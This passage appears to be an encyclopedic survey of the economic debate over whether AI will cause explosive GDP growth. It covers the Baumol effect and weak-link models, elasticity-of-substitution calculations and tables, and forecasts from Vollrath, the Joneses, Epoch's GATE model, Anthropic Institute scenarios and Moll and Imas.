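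Clancy explained his doubts with a model of invention in which every task is necessary. If machines do half of the tasks instantly, people can all work on the other half and finish in half the time, so invention goes only twice as fast. If machines take over only 1% of the tasks each year while invention becomes 1% harder, growth does not speed up. Besiroglu answered that computing power, unlike the number of people, can grow as fast as investors pay for it, so automation could be much faster than in the past. He estimated that AI could raise output ten- to a hundredfold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks.

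Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as drug trials, licensing rules, the time crops take to grow, and audiences who want to see human performers. Some sectors might escape them and progress explosively, but he thought these would probably become cheap and end up as a small share of GDP. This last step is the same as Vollrath's. The rest of Clancy's case is about weak links, which are tasks that output depends on and that improve slowly. Vollrath's argument can work even if AI can do every task, as long as people keep buying some things they do not want done faster or with less labor.

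In July 2023 Vollrath responded on the *Economic Growth Blog* with a post titled "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?" and subtitled "You don't even need to read this. The answer is No." He pointed out that people can use a better idea to produce more from the same inputs, or to produce the same amount from fewer. Suppose AI makes farming ten times as productive, partly through machines that recognize weeds and kill them with lasers. The world already grows enough to feed everyone, so people might keep food production where it is and use 90% less land. Farm output would not grow, but the environmental gain would be enormous.

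The example shows that a large improvement in one industry need not raise that industry's output. It is less convincing for the whole economy, because the land and workers that farming gives up can produce something else. Total output stays flat only if people choose to leave them unused, for instance by letting fields return to forest.

Vollrath had made a similar point about work in his review. If productivity grew by 30% a year and a third of that went into wages, pay would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would be paid four times as much by 35, and could retire or work 15 hours a week. People do work less as they grow richer, but the effect has been small. In Vollrath's own growth accounts, shorter hours took only 0.25 percentage points a year off American growth in 1950–2000. To cancel productivity growth of 30%, the economy would have to use 23% less capital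 and labor every year, and after ten years would be using 7% of what it uses now.

The choice to work less also matters little if machines do the work. When Davidson raised this, Vollrath asked how many robot servants one family could use, so his argument about inputs again depends on his argument about demand.

### Corn and computers

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, also reviewed Davidson's report and used farming to illustrate the Baumol effect. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Agriculture's share of American GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of percent because farmers became so productive and food so cheap, and further progress in farming now hardly affects total GDP.

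His other example is Moore's law, the rapid and sustained improvement of computer chips. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, and computers are useful in almost every industry, including research. Yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Computing is a better comparison for AI than corn because it is a general-purpose technology, and it has improved at the explosive rate for decades without making the economy grow that fast. But computers have not replaced people in most jobs, so the example leaves open what would happen if machines could.

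Jones doubted that even full automation would be enough. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but passengers arrive no sooner, and more cars on the road may slow them down. Raising productivity in transport by 30% a year would require new and much faster ways to travel. AI might invent them, but research also has slow steps. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people to build one.

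He estimated that income per person would rise by only 50% if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise using a σ of two thirds, which he regarded as a standard value. Jones thought 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, perhaps a decade, than as a sustained rate.

Economists still make similar arguments. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds slow organizational and political change to the limiting factors.

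### Growth as a measure of change

A 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, *On Not Feeling the AGI*, discussed an economic model from Epoch called GATE, which by default predicts additional growth of about 30% a year. The post also listed arguments against such rapid growth. In a comment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that the list left out the most convincing one, the Baumol effect, and quoted Vollrath's review, his 2023 post and Jones's review at length.

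According to nostalgebraist, GATE's design excludes the effect. The model includes many production tasks, but they all go into what is effectively a single consumer good, so spending cannot move from products that improve quickly to products that improve slowly. This is a fair criticism of using the model to forecast measured growth, though it does not show how much lower the forecast should be.

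The comment also argues that explosive growth is a poor proxy for how far AI will transform the economy. People who doubt the growth forecasts often seem to doubt that AI will be very capable, but these are separate questions. However capable AI became, humans might be unable to consume a hundred times as much as they do now, because a day has only 24 hours. Coey (2025) likewise argues in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that growth could stagnate while AI transforms broad sectors and greatly raises living standards. Philip Trammell adds that economists and AI forecasters commonly talk as if real GDP measured prosperity.

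Vollrath agrees with much of this. In his 2023 post he wrote that ideas "don't have to translate into economic growth to be amazing". This extends to AI the theme of *Fully Grown* that growth may be slow because people already have plenty of what has become cheap. It also limits how far his objection answers Open Philanthropy's original question. If measured growth can stay low while AI changes most of what people do, an argument that growth will stay low is a reason to define transformative AI by something other than growth, not a reason to think it impossible.

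### Which half of the book applies to AI

The objection uses only one part of *Fully Grown*, the shift to services. Vollrath attributes at most 0.2 percentage points of lost growth to that shift, compared with 0.80 to human capital. The human capital part may support the case for faster growth from AI. This is an inference from the book's accounting, and Vollrath did not make the argument in his review.

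AI systems that do the jobs of additional workers raise output without adding to the population, so they affect GDP per capita in the same way as a rise in the share of people who work. After 2000 that share fell by 0.35% a year. AI would have to do the work of about half a million additional Americans each year to offset the fall, and of somewhat more than a million to restore the rise of 1950–2000. Either would matter a great deal for an economy growing by 1% a year, but growth would still be far below 30%.

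The rise in women's employment gave a one-time boost, but the number of AI workers could keep growing after the gap was closed, with no limit like the one on human employment. Even if every American worked, including children and the very old, the working share would only about double.

This effect is separate from the one in Davidson's report. Vollrath's slowdown comes from having fewer workers per person, and it would occur even if ideas arrived at a constant rate. Davidson's effect depends on the number of people who can have ideas. If a country doubled in size with the same mix of ages, its working share would not change, but it would have twice as many potential inventors. The loop in Davidson's account also broke around 1880, while the working share of Americans was still rising in the 1990s. Marginal Revolution's *Is an Economic Growth Explosion Imminent?* (2024) quotes a paper on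 whether AI could make up for slower population growth, but its subject is the supply of ideas, not the ratio of workers to retirees.

AI could help with both problems, by doing ordinary jobs and by doing research. In ordinary jobs, the shift to services that Vollrath describes could limit how much AI makes up for an aging workforce. An aging country needs more nurses and carers, and many people may want a human being in those jobs. If they do, AI will relieve the shortage of workers mainly in other occupations, and people who leave those occupations will have to fill the caring jobs.

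## Replies to the objection, and estimates of how far slow sectors limit growth

Vollrath's objection works only if people keep spending heavily on a sector that AI improves slowly. People who expect explosive growth reply that there may be no such sector, or that it would take decades to matter. In 2025 and 2026, several economists tried to estimate how much slow tasks limit output. Their results range from growth of little more than 2% a year to growth that explodes before 2060. Both extremes come from the same model, under different assumptions about how fast machines improve.

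### How large is the slow sector?

Explosive growth requires fast progress only in products that take a large share of spending, so the initial size of the slow sector matters a great deal. Suppose σ is 0.5, and productivity rises by 30% a year in most of the economy but not at all in the rest.

| Years from the start | Average growth if the slow sector starts at 50% of spending | Average growth if it starts at 1% of spending |
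|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 30% |
| 10 | 6% | 29% |
| 20 | 2% | 26% |
| 30 | 1% | 20% |

If only 1% of spending goes to things that AI cannot improve, they barely slow growth for the first twenty years, during which output per unit of input rises about 150-fold. If their share of spending starts at half, growth is never explosive.

AI that could do all human work might leave no slow sector. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled when this would speed up growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). If people must always do some fixed share of the tasks, those tasks can hold growth down however good the machines become. If machines do every task needed to produce goods, output depends only on capital and productivity, and people can reinvest output in more machines. The growth rate then rises without limit as productivity improves. If machines also do all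 the research, output in the model can become infinite by a finite date. Real output can't be infinite, so this result means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons to expect such an acceleration. The number of AI workers can increase with output, as human populations once did. That number could grow very fast. If automation happens quickly, the gains arrive within a few years. They weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

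Even with full automation, Vollrath's point still applies to things people want from other people, such as exercise classes. But few people care whether a human processed their insurance claim or packed their groceries. A preference for human work prevents explosive growth only if the things it applies to already make up a large share of spending, or if progress in other sectors lasts long enough for that share to grow.

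Another reply is that a slow sector can become a fast one. Farming became one of the industries that improved fastest. Before that, when most people farmed and spent most of their income on food, an economist could have argued that slow progress in farming ruled out growth of 2% a year. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu noted that farming societies had probably grown much faster than hunter-gatherers, and that poor countries catching up with rich ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. However, the farming example does not show that every slow sector will speed up, and countries that are catching up can copy methods that already exist.

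### One consumer good, or many new ones

In GATE, the model that nostalgebraist criticized for having only one consumer good, growth accelerates long before automation is complete. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% a year requires automating close to 50–70% of tasks. Epoch's researchers were surprised to see such large effects so early. Because spending in GATE cannot shift between products, these figures are better evidence about how much an economy could produce than about measured GDP.

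Philip Trammell has gone further, with a counterexample in which new goods keep GDP growth slow even under full automation. The share-weighted formula helps explain how. A product that did not exist last year has no growth rate, so its arrival adds little to measured growth, however much people like it. Suppose the output of older products doubles every year, but people keep moving their spending to recent inventions that are still hard to make. If older products take 3% of spending and output of the newer ones grows by 2%, average growth is 0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 2%, or about 5%. Vollrath had conceded that new products might keep growth high for a while, but on Trammell's argument they could also keep it low while making people much better off.

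### What free cognitive work would add to GDP

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, thinks that AI could transform the economy but that weak links will delay the large gains. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Conversable Economist reports the essay's calculation that GDP would rise by only 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labor and that labor made up half of the economy's inputs.

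The reasoning starts from an equation for output that combines many tasks:

Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is its importance. Here σ measures how readily one task can replace another in production, not how readily households switch between products. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. If machines can do a task in unlimited amounts, its term in the sum therefore shrinks to zero, and output depends only on the tasks that remain. Dividing the new level of output by the old one gives

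(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of costs that went to the automated tasks. With s at 0.5 and σ at 0.2, this is 0.5^(−0.25), or 1.19.

The answer is very sensitive to σ. In the table, output today is 1.

| σ | Software becomes free (s = 2%) | A third of the economy becomes free | Half becomes free | Half becomes free, and the inputs it used move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.4 |
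| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 16 |

Davidson's fourfold rise, in his exchange with Benjamin Jones, is the entry for σ of two thirds in the fourth column.

Some of the assumptions behind the 19% are generous to AI. No technology is infinitely productive, and half of all inputs is a lot for cognitive labor, since all labor together receives around two thirds of GDP. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a third instead. With σ at 0.3, they put the gain at 18%, though the formula gives 19% for those values.

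The low value of σ, by contrast, makes slow sectors limit growth more. Jones and Tonetti reason that σ between tasks cannot be higher than the overall elasticity between capital and labor, because firms can also respond to prices by moving whole tasks from people to machines. One survey of the research puts that broader elasticity at 0.3, and two more recent papers put it at 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti also note that computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. That is what one would expect with σ below 1, but it does not settle whether σ is 0.2, which would make the gain from free cognitive work 19%, or 0.5, which would make it 100%.

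The formula also holds the amount of every other task fixed, but lawyers and programmers whose work became free would presumably do something else. If all the inputs moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already in use, output would rise 2.4-fold instead of 1.19-fold, even with σ at 0.2. The 2.4-fold estimate is too optimistic, because programmers would need time to become good electricians, but 19% is too low as a long-run estimate. Spread over twenty years, a 1.19-fold rise adds about 0.9% a year to growth and a 2.4-fold rise adds 4.4%, both far below 30%. If σ were two thirds, all the inputs moved and the gain took only ten years, growth would be above 20% a year, but only for those ten years.

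### How much automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how weak links have worked in the past. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. At that moment costs are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, because machines keep improving quickly and people do not. This gives

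TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus anything the model does not explain.

Jones and Tonetti took most of their numbers from official statistics, but these don't measure the share of tasks that machines perform. So they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, firms automated 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

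Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises their measured productivity. With σ at 0.3, this effect can explain all the growth in labor's productivity, so baseline growth is at most −0.1% a year. To produce TFP growth of 1.2%, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, TFP growth since then would have been 87% lower.

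These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation, the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also assume that firms automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first, which is plausible but untested. The finding that better machines account for most growth is therefore much less certain than its use of official data might lead readers to think.

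### An explosion that takes decades

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to project growth. Automation produces more ideas, which make further automation possible. Weak links slow this loop but do not stop it.

If machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Slides by Jones from May 2026 show somewhat faster growth in both cases, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the newer figure for growth in 2040 as 13%. Jones and Tonetti warned in March that the numbers might change, and they released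 a further version in November.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they can, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of all tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower projection, growth looks the same in both cases for 75 years, so we could not tell which case we were in from growth figures over the next few decades.

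Whether growth explodes when the last human tasks dwindle but never quite vanish depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

Φn / (1−Φ)

where n is population growth. For private business Φ is 0.95, and with n at 1% long-run growth is 19% a year, although the economy would take centuries to approach it. If Φ were 0.90 the answer would be 9%, and at 0.97 it would be 32%. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely. The projections for the next few decades deserve more weight than the long-run rates.

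Bayesian Investor, a blogger who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, objects that a century of data cannot show the effect of machines that learn many kinds of task at once. He expects robots to do most general labor by about 2030, and argues that σ stops mattering once human labor no longer limits output. His argument about timing is stronger, because the slower projection assumes that a past trend will continue, and AI may already have broken it. But σ matters for any slow input, not just human labor, and he himself expects limits such as energy to hold back growth after 2030.

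### Scenarios for 2030, and a bet

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a model with a shorter horizon in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set σ at 0.5 and assume GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

| Scenario | GDP growth in 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
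|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | +32% |

In the substantial scenario, AI can help with 30% of work, people use it for 40% of that work, and it cuts the cost of the work they use it for by about 36%. Measured TFP rises by about 3%. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% lower than without AI, and wages in other jobs end up 34% higher. As in the Baumol effect, the work AI does not improve becomes relatively expensive.

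Growth of 15% is compatible with the small gains in Charles Jones's calculation, because nearly all of the 32% arrives after 2027. A limited rise in the level of GDP can look like explosive growth if it happens in three years. For growth to continue at that rate, AI would have to move on to physical work, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it may understate growth.

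Jones has a financial interest in the subject. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026, according to the author's note in 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay. According to the same note, Anthropic approached him when the essay was in proofs, so the essay's modest estimates predate the job, but the Institute's scenarios do not.

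In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect an explosion in what AI can do, but not in GDP. They suggest GDP growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. They recommend thinking first about the level of GDP, rather than its growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in fifteen years, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in that time.

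They argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what it automates.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much value.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

The condition about spending is close to Vollrath's objection. Moll and Imas add that spending could also go to jobs too messy to automate and to scarce physical inputs. The condition about buyers raises a different problem, because households that lose their wages may want what machines produce but be unable to pay for it.

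The list shows how many conditions have to be met, but they are not independent. AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate other work quickly. Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would come close to losing in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

### American growth since 2020

The American economy has recently grown faster than it did in the years Vollrath studied. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, GDP fell about 2% in 2020, rebounded about 6% in 2021 and grew 2.5–3% a year from 2022 to 2024. GDP per person grew by an average of between 1.5% and 2% a year from 2019 to 2024, compared with 1.00% in 2000–2016. Productivity growth has also increased.

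AI probably explains little of this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff (2026) find that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the pickup likely reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Investment in data centers has risen sharply, but that is spending on AI rather than a productivity gain from using it.

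Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, reports on a paper in which economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimate that the American "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year and ask why this growth is so hard to see in GDP. Part of the reason may be that the AI economy is still small. A product that accounts for 0.01% of spending and grows by 2,000% in a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. Whether AI's contribution increases depends on whether people spend more on it as it gets cheaper, or less, as they have on computers since 2000.

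The small effect so far is only weak evidence about which forecast is right. Korinek and colleagues point out that it fits both modest change and the early stage of extreme change, since their scenarios barely differ before 2028.
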